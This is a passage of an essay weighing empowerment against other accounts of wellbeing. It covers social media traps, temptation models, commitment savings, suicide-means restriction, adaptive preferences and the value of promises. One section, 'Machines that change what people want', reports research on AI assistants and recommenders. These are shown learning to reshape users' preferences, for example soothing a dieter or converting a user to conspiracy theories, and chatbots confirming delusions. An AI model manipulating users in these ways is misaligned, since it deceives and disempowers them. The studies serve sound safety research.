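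Velleman acknowledges that under this policy, some patients who would benefit from help will not get it. His argument also applies less well where patients already have the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, because many of them are already alive partly by choice. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, a reply to Velleman, considers letting people decide in advance by adding a clause about euthanasia to the documents in which they already refuse treatments such as resuscitation. A healthy fifty-year-old is under less pressure from relatives than a dependent eighty-year-old. But anyone who left the clause out might later have to explain why, so deciding in advance would probably reduce the burden without removing it.

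The argument shows that a right can harm even people who use it perfectly, but not how many patients would feel the pressure or how severe it would be. Velleman doesn't reach an overall verdict. The right would also spare other patients months of suffering, and only evidence about both groups could settle which policy is better.

### Apps that many users wish away

Researchers have put a dollar value on one modern case of harm through other people's reactions. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. The researchers asked users how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university, themselves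 included, to deactivate together. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid and whether they lost access.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted to quit when the others had been asked to quit as well | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
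| Share of users who valued the platform's existence negatively | 60% | 46% |

Let u(1, X) be how well off a person is using the platform when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) how well off the same person is without it. Bursztyn and colleagues set u(0, 0), life with no platform at all, to zero. Quitting alone makes a user worse off by u(1, X) − u(0, X), which is $55 for TikTok. The platform's existence is worth u(1, X), which is −$24, so u(0, X) is −$79. The average user loses $24 by being on TikTok but would lose $79 by being the only one off it, so staying is the sensible choice, and the calculation doesn't assume that anyone lacks self-control or misjudges anything.

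People who had declined the option were worse off too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary for the Brookings Institution, reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something for the campus to be without it for a month, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram. When the researchers asked users who wanted a collective break why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, so the answers don't simply reflect a dislike of technology.

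The collective shutdown was partly hypothetical, because it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. A month's break is also different from abolition. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence in the payment questions, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the average value was close to zero, and slightly fewer than half of users valued its existence negatively. The participants were all college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than most people's do.

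Even so, the results undermine the common assumption that an option helps people if each of them would demand money to give it up. The app passes that test for every student, so a machine that empowered students one at a time would give it to all of them. A machine that modelled the whole campus might detect that students without the app lose some influence over their friends' plans, but its goal of empowering them would not include reducing their anxiety about being left out.

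Companies can profit by making life worse for people who don't buy their products. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that iPhones show messages from other brands of phone in green bubbles, which may help sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one. They think their findings most clearly support restricting design features that increase the fear of missing out.

### The cost of resisting temptation

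Thaler's dinner guests may have been glad to lose the cashews even if they could have stopped eating, because resisting is tiring. In most economic models of self-control, people want to remove a temptation only if they expect to give in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow for people who expect to resist but would still prefer to have the temptation removed.

They give each option x two values. The commitment utility, u(x), is how good the option is for someone who has no alternative to it, and the temptation utility, v(x), is how strongly it attracts the person at the moment of choice. A menu A is then worth

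U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both ranging over A

The person picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between judgement and craving. Self-control lowers the person's utility by the difference between the temptation value of the most tempting option and that of the option they pick.

Suppose a worker with a bonus can save it (u = 10, v = 0) or spend it (u = 4, v = 5).

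| Menu | Highest u + v | Most tempting v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Save or spend | 10 (save) | 5 | 5 |
| Spend | 9 | 5 | 4 |

With both options open, the worker saves, because 10 is more than 9. But resisting the temptation to spend subtracts 5 from the menu's value, so adding the option to spend halves that value without changing what the worker does. If spending were more tempting, with v = 7, its total would be 11 and the worker would spend. The menu would then be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as if spending were the only option.

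Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from four conditions on how people rank menus. The distinctive one is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu must be no better than A and no worse than B. This rules out some plausible cases. A person who wants to keep a choice open because their tastes may change could value the combined menu above either part. And if temptations add up, a shop with ten kinds of cake might be worse than a shop with any one of them alone, whereas in the formula only the most tempting cake counts.

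Older models treat a person facing temptation as a series of selves who want different things. Removing a tempting option is then never clearly an improvement, because it helps the morning self, who wants to resist, at the expense of the evening self, who wants to give in. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences stay the same throughout the day, so removing an unwanted temptation makes the person better off without qualification. Treating preferences as constant makes it easier to justify removing options, but it is an assumption about whose judgement counts. Someone who regards the evening's craving as a real preference could reject it.

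Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants earned money for a tedious task that required attention, and could be tempted to give up some of it to read a sensational story about someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three options: having the story available, not having it available, and having to read it. Depending on how strictly Toussaert classified the answers, 23% to 36% ranked not having it available first, having it available second, and having to read it last. Almost all of them predicted that they would resist. Some were randomly given the choice anyway, and only one of them read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants.

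Participants who faced the choice also did somewhat worse at the task, which suggests that resisting took effort. A story about a stranger is a mild temptation, and most participants did not show this pattern. But the finding matters for measuring harm, because someone who watched only what people did would have seen almost no problem. Toussaert points out that a smoking ban may help people who have already quit avoid starting again.

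### Savings accounts that people can't open

If people know that temptation harms them, some should be willing to restrict their own options. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* at a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered customers an account from which they couldn't withdraw money, except in emergencies, until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so customers with no self-control problem and no relatives asking for money had little reason to want it.

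Of the 710 customers who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. After a year, average bank savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among customers assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to about 81% of what customers had held at the start. Women whose survey answers showed them to be impatient about today but patient about the future were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. Customers also seemed content with the restriction, because they renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date.

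The evidence for a large gain in savings is weaker than the figure of 81% suggests. The estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. On average, people offered the account increased their savings by 288 pesos more than a group who were visited and encouraged to save in their ordinary accounts, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The offer did make people about 6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to increase their savings at all. Half of the new accounts never held more than the minimum deposit of 100 pesos. After two and a half years, the gain had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

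In that later work, they also found that the account gave women more say in household decisions. A woman who can't withdraw her money has one fewer option at the bank, but she may have more influence at home because, like the cashier without the combination, she can't give in to pressure to hand the money over.

People don't always choose the right restriction. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine trial, which offered customers an account where they promised to make weekly deposits and set their own penalty for falling more than two deposits behind. People offered the account saved an average of 429 pesos more than a comparison group. But 55% of those who opened one defaulted and paid the penalty, usually between $3.50 and $7. They seem to have overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

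In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 people contracts that would penalise them for missing a target for gym visits and pay them nothing extra for meeting it. Many people accepted contracts to go more often, and these contracts did increase exercise. But about half of those people also accepted a contract to go less often. Few people need help with both, so many participants had probably not thought carefully about what the contracts would do. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, and that a simple subsidy for each visit could have produced the same amount of exercise more efficiently.

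A chance to restrict oneself is also an option, and people can misuse it like any other. Taking a temptation away therefore helps only when someone correctly judges what the person would be better off without, and the person's own signature is imperfect evidence of that. (Some commitments have a different purpose, because they create a good that could not exist without them.)

### Harm that lasts

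Some options let a person do permanent harm in a moment, and the most studied example is access to the means of suicide. Suicidal crises often pass quickly, and about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Restricting one means would save no lives if everyone who lost access to it turned to another, so researchers have looked at total suicides as well as suicides by the restricted means.

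In 2006, the Israeli army stopped soldiers from taking their weapons home at weekends. Lubin and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents*, found that the suicide rate among soldiers then fell by 40%. Most of the fall came at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. If soldiers had postponed their attempts until weekdays, the weekday rate should have risen.

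Sri Lanka restricted its most toxic pesticides in the 1990s. *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell et al., 2007) reported that the national suicide rate halved over the following decade. It found no sign that trends in unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse or the civil war explained the fall. One country's history can't rule out every other cause, but such a large fall makes it very unlikely that everyone who would have used these pesticides switched to another method.

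Some substitution does happen. Pirkis and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, combined studies of barriers at places where many people had died. Deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at similar sites nearby. Because the protected sites had accounted for so many deaths, total deaths of this kind across the cities still fell by 28%.

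Most people lose very little from these restrictions, and few other restrictions have such a favourable balance of benefit to loss. Soldiers who must leave their rifles at the base over the weekend lose an option that almost none of them have a good use for, and the restriction saves a few of their lives.

Sports betting is a harder case because many people enjoy it and lose only small amounts. In 2018, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept it illegal in most states, and most states have since legalised it, many of them allowing it on phones. They did so in different years, so researchers could compare households in states that had legalised betting with households in states that had not yet.

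*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used credit records to find that the average credit score fell by about 0.3% after a state legalised sports betting, and by about 1% where people could bet online. These declines are small, but the averages include people who never bet. In states with online betting, bankruptcies rose by 25% to 30%, and more people fell behind on debts.

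*Gambling Away Stability* (2024), by Baker and colleagues, follows bank and card transactions and finds that the money for betting came largely from savings and investments, not from other gambling or entertainment. The harm was concentrated among households already short of money, whose card debts and overdrafts increased. Transaction records can't show how much the bettors enjoyed themselves, so they don't establish that legalising betting left bettors worse off as a group. But for the people whom betting bankrupted, the pleasure is unlikely to have outweighed the harm.

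### Whether harm is only lost power

Defenders of empowerment can reply that most lasting injuries also reduce a person's future options. A dead person can do nothing, an addict can do less each year, and a bankrupt person can't borrow. A machine that plans far enough ahead would therefore prevent these injuries to preserve empowerment, without a separate rule against harm. On this view, a fence at the top of the stairs empowers a small child, because a fall could leave the child dead or disabled. Similarly, people who lock away an addictive drug give up one option now to keep many more for later.

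The original measure doesn't support this answer, however long its horizon. A person in a hall with seven safe rooms, each leading to eight further places, can reach 56 places in two steps, which gives 5.81 bits of empowerment. If the hall also has a door to a room that kills anyone who enters, death counts as one more distinguishable outcome. The total rises to 57 and the person's empowerment to 5.83 bits, even though someone already in the deadly room has none.

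A machine can count the door as a loss only if it predicts how likely the person is to go through it. Each safe room gives 3 bits of further empowerment and the deadly one gives none. If the person enters the deadly room by mistake one time in a hundred, expected empowerment after the first step is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 bits instead of 3. A machine that maximises this expected value would score higher by locking the door.

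To recognize that the fence helps the child, the machine has to predict that this child might run for the stairs, and that takes a model of human error. Some defenders disagree. They think the machine could use its own, more accurate understanding of the world in place of the child's, and so predict what a fall would do. But predicting the harm from a fall is not enough, because a perfectly careful child would never fall, and the fence would only get in that child's way.

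With such predictions added, the answer works well for death and addiction. It also covers much of the damage from gambling, since people who lose their savings can do less afterwards. It works less well for the other cases. A worker who resists spending a bonus has the same money and abilities as one who was never tempted, so the machine would measure no loss, although Gul and Pesendorfer's formula halves the value of the menu. Likewise, a patient who has to justify staying alive may be as able to act as before.

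The machine would also register no loss from a minor operation without anaesthetic if the patient recovered completely. Severe pain stops people from concentrating and sleeping, so lost empowerment is a fair warning sign of long illness. But it is a poor measure of how bad pain is, because an hour of agony may take away fewer options than a month without a driving licence.

Shame and grief create the same problem, and sometimes the measure moves in the wrong direction. A woman who has spent years caring for a dying husband may have more free time, money and places to go after his death. Her empowerment has risen at what may be the worst time of her life. If the machine also counts the husband's empowerment, it will record a loss, but that loss will be small if he could do very little by then, and it won't include her grief.

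The measure also counts nearly every death as a loss, because death ends whatever control a person still had. Velleman would disagree, because he thinks death can benefit some patients. A machine that counted only future options would keep such a patient alive as long as they had any control left, even if all they could do was press a button.

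## Preferences that have adapted to few options

People who have few options sometimes stop wanting more, and then they can be satisfied with very little. Asking people how satisfied they are can therefore be a misleading way to measure wellbeing, though it may reflect pain and grief that a count of options leaves out.

In a fable by Aesop, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to challenge utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. By that measure, a farmer who fences off the vine does the fox no harm, because the fox doesn't want the grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never eat them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify the fence. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

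### Adapting and planning

Elster thinks some adjustments are compatible with autonomy. A dancer who injures her knee may decide to give up performing and learn to love teaching. Elster calls this character planning, and he considers it autonomous because the dancer knows what she is doing and why. The fox changes his mind without noticing. His adjustment also tends to go too far and to work by disparaging what is out of reach, whereas a planner can fit her wants exactly to her possibilities, usually by learning to value what she has.

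The line between adaptive preferences and deliberately planned ones is hard to draw. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster sometimes describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the dancer's decision has causes too. He also describes it as unconscious, but so are most changes in what people want, including getting hungry. Third, he suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while planners follow their preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife wants to be obedient and therefore unconsciously suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes. She is following a preference about what to prefer, but she seems no freer than the fox.

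Colburn proposes that adapted preferences are defective when they result from covert influence, a cause that the person could not recognise while it worked. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that a hidden cause makes a preference defective. Someone may learn why she came to like ice cream and go on liking it. Luc Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) suggests another difference between the two processes in its title, that only the character planner ends up with preferences that fit together. The fox still likes ripe fruit in general, so his distaste for this bunch of grapes makes little sense.

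### Widows who said they were well

Amartya Sen's best-known evidence of adaptation is a health survey taken in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, which Jessica Begon recounts in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness. The figures probably come from Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Sen attributes the difference to women being used to eating last and expecting poor health. A government that gave medical care to the least satisfied would have treated the widowers first.

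The figures can't show whether the widows felt well or had learned that complaining was useless. The difference hardly matters to a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it matters more for a theory of wellbeing, because a widow who felt ill and kept quiet had not adapted her preferences.

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, found a clearer case in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her 2000 book, she describes severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were pleased with the changes and would not have chosen to go back.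 This is better evidence than the survey because the same women had experienced life before and after the programme, although some may have told a foreign visitor what they thought she hoped to hear.

Measuring those women's welfare by their satisfaction would have shown little wrong before the programme and much wrong after it, because their discontent had risen sharply. Nussbaum rejects this measure, which she calls subjective welfarism. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that people's desires have no bearing on what is good, because it ignores what the women learned from experiencing life before and after the programme.

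Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for. An Indian organisation of self-employed women made videos encouraging poor women to learn new trades. Nussbaum points out that nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day. So better information alone does not make a preference trustworthy. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habitual preference for having something on her list of central capabilities, such as adequate food or safety from assault, but disregard an equally habitual preference for going without it.

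### Why adaptation is a problem for both measures

Suppose a woman has only one way of life open to her and is content with it. She would report no problem in a satisfaction survey, but her empowerment is zero. Persuading someone to be content with a single option doesn't raise her empowerment, because the formula for channel capacity doesn't include her feelings. Empowerment is therefore a better measure than satisfaction for detecting deprivation that people have grown used to, which is one of the best reasons to measure options.

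Now suppose that a reform opens three more ways of life, all better than hers, raising her empowerment to 2 bits. If she has learned that such lives are not for women like her, she will carry on as before, though the new options might still help her daughters. Since empowerment doesn't depend on people's habits, the measure still counts the reform as a complete success.

*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate role after getting small business loans. Its explanation draws on people's need for recognition. On that view, a woman's neighbours may respect her for being a deferential wife, and a loan that lets her stop deferring doesn't replace the respect she would lose.

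The philosopher Serene Khader criticises development agencies that call such loans empowering. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that extra choices or income empower people only if they lead to greater flourishing. One of her examples is a woman whose husband becomes more violent when she starts to earn. The reviewer agrees with the principle but dislikes the example because it makes the woman's prospects depend on how a violent man reacts. The reviewer thinks it would be better to raise her income and reduce the violence.

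### Reasons to accept very little

Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences worry that it lets comfortable outsiders dismiss what poor or disabled people say about their own lives. Donald Bruckner argues that adapting is often rational because people have limited time and energy, and wanting what is within reach is a sensible way to use them. He would trust an adapted preference if the person endorses it on reflection, and he later specified that the person must consider both what the preference is for and how it arose. It is hard to decide how much reflection to require. Requiring too little would accept nearly any habit, but hardly anyone could meet a standard of full information about every alternative.

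Khader thinks outsiders often mistake a bargain for a preference. She gives the example of a woman who doesn't want unprotected sex but risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband, because she depends on him for income and physical safety. Similarly, a hungry widow who feeds her children first may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to support her later. Khader also warns against treating an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one.

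She keeps the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that meet three conditions. They conflict with basic flourishing, they formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and people might give them up after examining them and experiencing better conditions. Her definition doesn't require the adaptation to be unconscious or irrational. Even when a preference meets all three conditions, she wants outsiders to work out with the people concerned what a good life would be.

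Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defends measuring wellbeing by preferences and argues that critics confuse preferring something with craving it. A preference is a disposition to choose, so a person can prefer clean water without craving it or knowing it is available. The fox in Aesop's fable would jump for the grapes if someone lowered the vine, so he preferred them all along. Baber uses her own diet as an example. She has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter without craving any, but she would still be better off if she could eat cheese without gaining weight. Ending the craving removes her frustration, but satisfying the preference would also give her the cheese.

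This reply rescues the desire theory but makes it harder to apply. To learn what people would choose from options they have never had, someone must predict their choices or let them try the options. The theory also loses much of its appeal for economists, who can't infer such preferences from actual choices.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, objects to Nussbaum's test in particular. Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, points to the growing number of disabled people who report that they are fine. As Begon explains the objection, Nussbaum's list includes bodily health, so a disabled person who is happy with a disabled life seems to prefer something worse, and the test dismisses that preference as adaptive. This reasoning risks being circular, because the list is supposed to reflect what people with reliable preferences agree on, but people who reject an item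 on the list count as unreliable. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives.

### Six tests for one brick carrier

Nussbaum also writes about Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln. Women there earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not complain about any of this, though she defended herself against physical abuse. The table applies each writer's test to her acceptance of the job. Barnes's test is implied by Barnes's own objection.

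| Writer | Test | Result for Jayamma |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did she stop wanting better pay, without noticing, because she couldn't get it? | Unclear. She may have decided not to waste energy on it, or never have wanted it |
| Nussbaum | Is the preference for something that people should not have to accept? | Yes, so it is a bad basis for policy |
| Bruckner | Would she endorse it after reflecting on what it is for and how it arose? | She might endorse staying calm but not the wage |
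| Khader | Does it conflict with flourishing, did it form in bad conditions, and might she give it up in better ones? | Probably yes to all three, unless she is only making the best of a bad bargain |
| Baber | Would she take a better job if someone offered it? | Probably, so her preferences never adapted |
| Barnes | Is there evidence of harm that doesn't depend on dismissing her own view? | Yes, she gets less money for heavier work |

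Most of these tests depend on answers that only Jayamma could give. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed Jayamma's idea of her rights with her, and calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thinking speculative. But Baber's claim that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job is also a guess, though a more plausible one.

Begon avoids the disagreement by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to a person's wellbeing from those that are a poor guide to what justice entitles the person to. Jayamma could be entirely rational and still be owed equal pay, just as the widows were owed medical care however satisfied they were. This distinction protects people's claims without calling them irrational. But it doesn't settle how well Jayamma's life is going, because people can be owed things that would not make them happier.

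Offering Jayamma a better job would be more informative than any of the tests. If she took it, nobody would need to decide whether her old preference was defective. Adding options has this practical advantage as a policy, because it can help people without first judging their preferences. If she refused, her reason would matter. She might fear her husband's reaction, believe that such work is for men, or like the company at the kiln, and a measure of empowerment would treat all three cases alike.

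### American women's happiness

The women in Andhra Pradesh became less satisfied as their prospects improved, and something similar may have happened on a much larger scale in the United States. *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2009) found that American women had become less happy over 35 years, both absolutely and relative to men, although their lives had improved by many objective measures. In the 1970s, women typically reported being happier than men, but by the time of the study the gap had closed and was beginning to reverse. The relative decline appeared in several datasets, across demographic groups and in other industrialised countries.

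One explanation is that women's expectations rose faster than their circumstances improved. A woman who once compared her life with her neighbour's may have begun to compare it with her male colleagues' lives. If so, the high scores of the 1970s partly reflected low expectations, as the widows' reports of good health did, and the later decline doesn't show that women's lives got worse.

Another explanation is that new opportunities gave women more work, because many took paid jobs and still did most of the housework. But The Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's magazine, reports that the decline held for stay-at-home mothers as well as working ones, which is hard to explain if double workloads were the main cause. According to *The Mystery of Declining Female Happiness* (2009), a blog post about the study, Stevenson and Wolfers also reject single parenthood and inadequate family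 policy as explanations. They suggest that women may be more sensitive than men to large social changes, in which case the decline might have little to do with women's options.

Later researchers questioned this finding. In 2011, the economist Chris Herbst used a different American survey and found that life satisfaction had fallen about equally for men and women since the mid-1980s. A more basic problem is that surveys usually offer a few ordered answers, such as "very happy" and "pretty happy", and nobody knows how far apart these are. In 2019, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that plausible assumptions about the distances can reverse many well-known results, including this one.

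The trend is therefore weak evidence that more options make people unhappy. Defenders of options should also be careful about explaining it by rising expectations. If they count every rise in happiness as a benefit of freedom and every fall as the end of an illusion, no survey could count against them. The women in Andhra Pradesh could say that they would not go back. It would help to ask women who remember the earlier period of this trend whether they would, though the later period will have shaped their preferences.

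### Machines that change what people want

The philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out that one can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit what a person wants or by changing what the person wants to fit the facts. A machine that maximises satisfaction has a reason to use whichever is easier.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, so the assistant learns to help her eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

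To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the function that scores a machine's actions change along with the person. In a simplified notation, let θₜ be the person's state of mind at time t, and R(aₜ; θₜ) the score that the person in that state would give to the machine's action aₜ. A system that tries to please people at every moment maximises

Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)

Their example is Bob, whom a recommendation system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but rates it at +100 once they have converted him. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and doing so for ten steps scores 800. By this scoring, the system should convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

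Judging everything by the person's original state of mind, θ₀, and so maximising Σ R(aₜ; θ₀), solves the problem for Bob only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would show him conspiracy theories for ever. Likewise, a therapy chatbot that worked from a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question.

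Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including these two. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the machine could do nothing in many settings. They also observe that good influence can produce the same scores as Bob's. For example, a village might resent a hygiene programme at first and later welcome it. Because the scores can be the same in both cases, someone has to judge which changes are improvements, and philosophers have not agreed on a test for that.

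A machine that maximised empowerment would have less reason to manipulate Bob, because channel capacity doesn't depend on R and making him easier to please wouldn't help the machine. It would also have no reason to protect him, since a conspiracy theorist can do as many things as anyone else. Cannell's narrower measure, which counts only what people are likely to be able to reach, might capture some of the harm, because plans based on false beliefs often fail.

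Evidence about real chatbots suggests that people often like conversations that may weaken their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. Unlike Klyubin and his co-authors, they define a conversation as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own or their actions less consistent with their values. By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered, and people can be disempowered without losing any options.

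The classifiers mostly rated the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. The most common severe type was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion that the government was following them. Moderate or severe potential for any type of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

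Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for distorted beliefs, for value judgements left to the chatbot and for actions left to it, such as writing every message to a partner.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values, and often regretted it. Some had sent messages drafted by the chatbot, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs, and most of those people continued to hold them. Like the widows' answers, their high ratings are poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

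The ratings are limited evidence because users chose whether to give them, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less compliant chatbot. Some users may also have thought it over and chosen to defer to the chatbot, which Sharma and colleagues do not regard as disempowering in itself. When the researchers selected answers using a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, disempowering answers did not become much more or less common. Training chatbots on such predictions therefore may not make the problem worse, but companies can't rely on it as a fix. Asking users again a month later would catch more regret, but it would still miss people who never discover that the chatbot misled them.

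## Goods that require giving options up

People who may change their minds, or who don't yet know what suits them, have good reason to keep their options open. But some goods, such as a promise or a marriage, exist only for people who give up other options. To advise someone well, a helper has to know whether keeping an option open will teach the person something or only delay or spoil what they want.

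### When waiting pays

The standard argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. Nobody can restore a wilderness once it is developed, but people who leave it alone can still develop it later, when they may know more about its value. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when the future is uncertain and people have a chance to learn more.

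Suppose someone is considering selling a family farm, and the sale is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or −60 to them. They will learn which in a year, but waiting reduces any gain by 10%.

| What the owner does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sells now | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) | 20 |
| Waits a year, learns the truth and sells only if it is good | 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 | 45 |
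| Waits a year, learns nothing and then sells | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |

Waiting a year more than doubles the expected value if the owner will learn the truth within the year, and lowers it by 2 otherwise. Waiting is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of learning the truth in that time is above 2/27, or about 7%. If the news is certain to come but slow, it is worth waiting up to eight years for. But if the owner waits ten years and learns nothing, the value of selling falls from 20 to 7.

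*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the net value of waiting. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who will wait anyway, which for the farm is 45 − 18 = 27. The net value of waiting compares waiting with selling at once, so it is 45 − 20 = 25. If no news is coming, quasi-option value is zero and the net value of waiting is 18 − 20 = −2.

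An owner who hasn't sold the farm can still sell or keep it, which gives 1 bit of empowerment whether or not news is coming. A machine that maximised open options would therefore advise waiting in both cases, and would repeat the advice every year. It would also recommend a longer engagement both to a couple who met six weeks ago and to a couple who have lived together for fifteen years, although only the first couple is likely to learn much from it.

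The farm example assumes that a sale is worth the same whether or not the owner could reverse it. An owner who could cancel a bad sale for free would do best, because selling now would then be worth 50. Most purchases work this way, which is why people like shops that give refunds, but promises do not.

### Promises, marriages and vocations

Suppose a patient needs a lift to hospital for an operation. Missing it would mean a loss of 100 to her, and a taxi would cost 20. If a friend intends to drive her unless something better turns up, he will fail to appear 30% of the time. Relying on him carries an expected loss of 30, so she books the taxi. If he promises to come, he will fail only 5% of the time. Her expected loss is then 5, so she doesn't book the taxi and is better off by 15. If he could withdraw his promise whenever something better turned up, it would only be a forecast of what he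 would do, and she would need the taxi again.

Giving up an option is part of what a promise is, a connection philosophers call constitutive. A friend can't promise someone their morning while keeping it free for better offers, even with perfect self-control. A savings account that people lock against temptation is different, because savers with perfect self-control would have no use for the lock.

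A promise provides more than reliability. If the patient's friend had such regular habits that anyone could predict his movements with 95% accuracy, she could do without the taxi, but she would have no claim on him, and he would do her no wrong by staying in bed. This matters more in a marriage. A husband might review his marriage every January and always find it better than the alternatives. His wife may confidently predict that he will stay, but she would probably prefer a husband who didn't conduct such reviews.

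A vocation can require giving up options because time is limited, and also because giving them up is part of the vocation itself. A violinist who practises six hours a day can't also train as a surgeon, but she would gladly do both if the days were longer. A monk who kept a flat and a girlfriend in reserve would not have taken his vows in any serious sense. Parenthood takes time and money like any large project, but a child also needs parents who don't regard leaving as an option.

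These cases are awkward for empowerment as a measure. The original measure counts everything a person could physically do, so a promise to get up at six doesn't change it, because the person can still stay in bed. Cannell's narrower measure counts only what a person is likely to be able to reach, so it might record a loss for the friend. Defenders of empowerment can fairly reply that the patient gains a reliable lift, and that people who keep their promises find it easier to get help with their own plans. Promises may well increase people's power overall, but this explains the lift to hospital better than it explains the monk's case.

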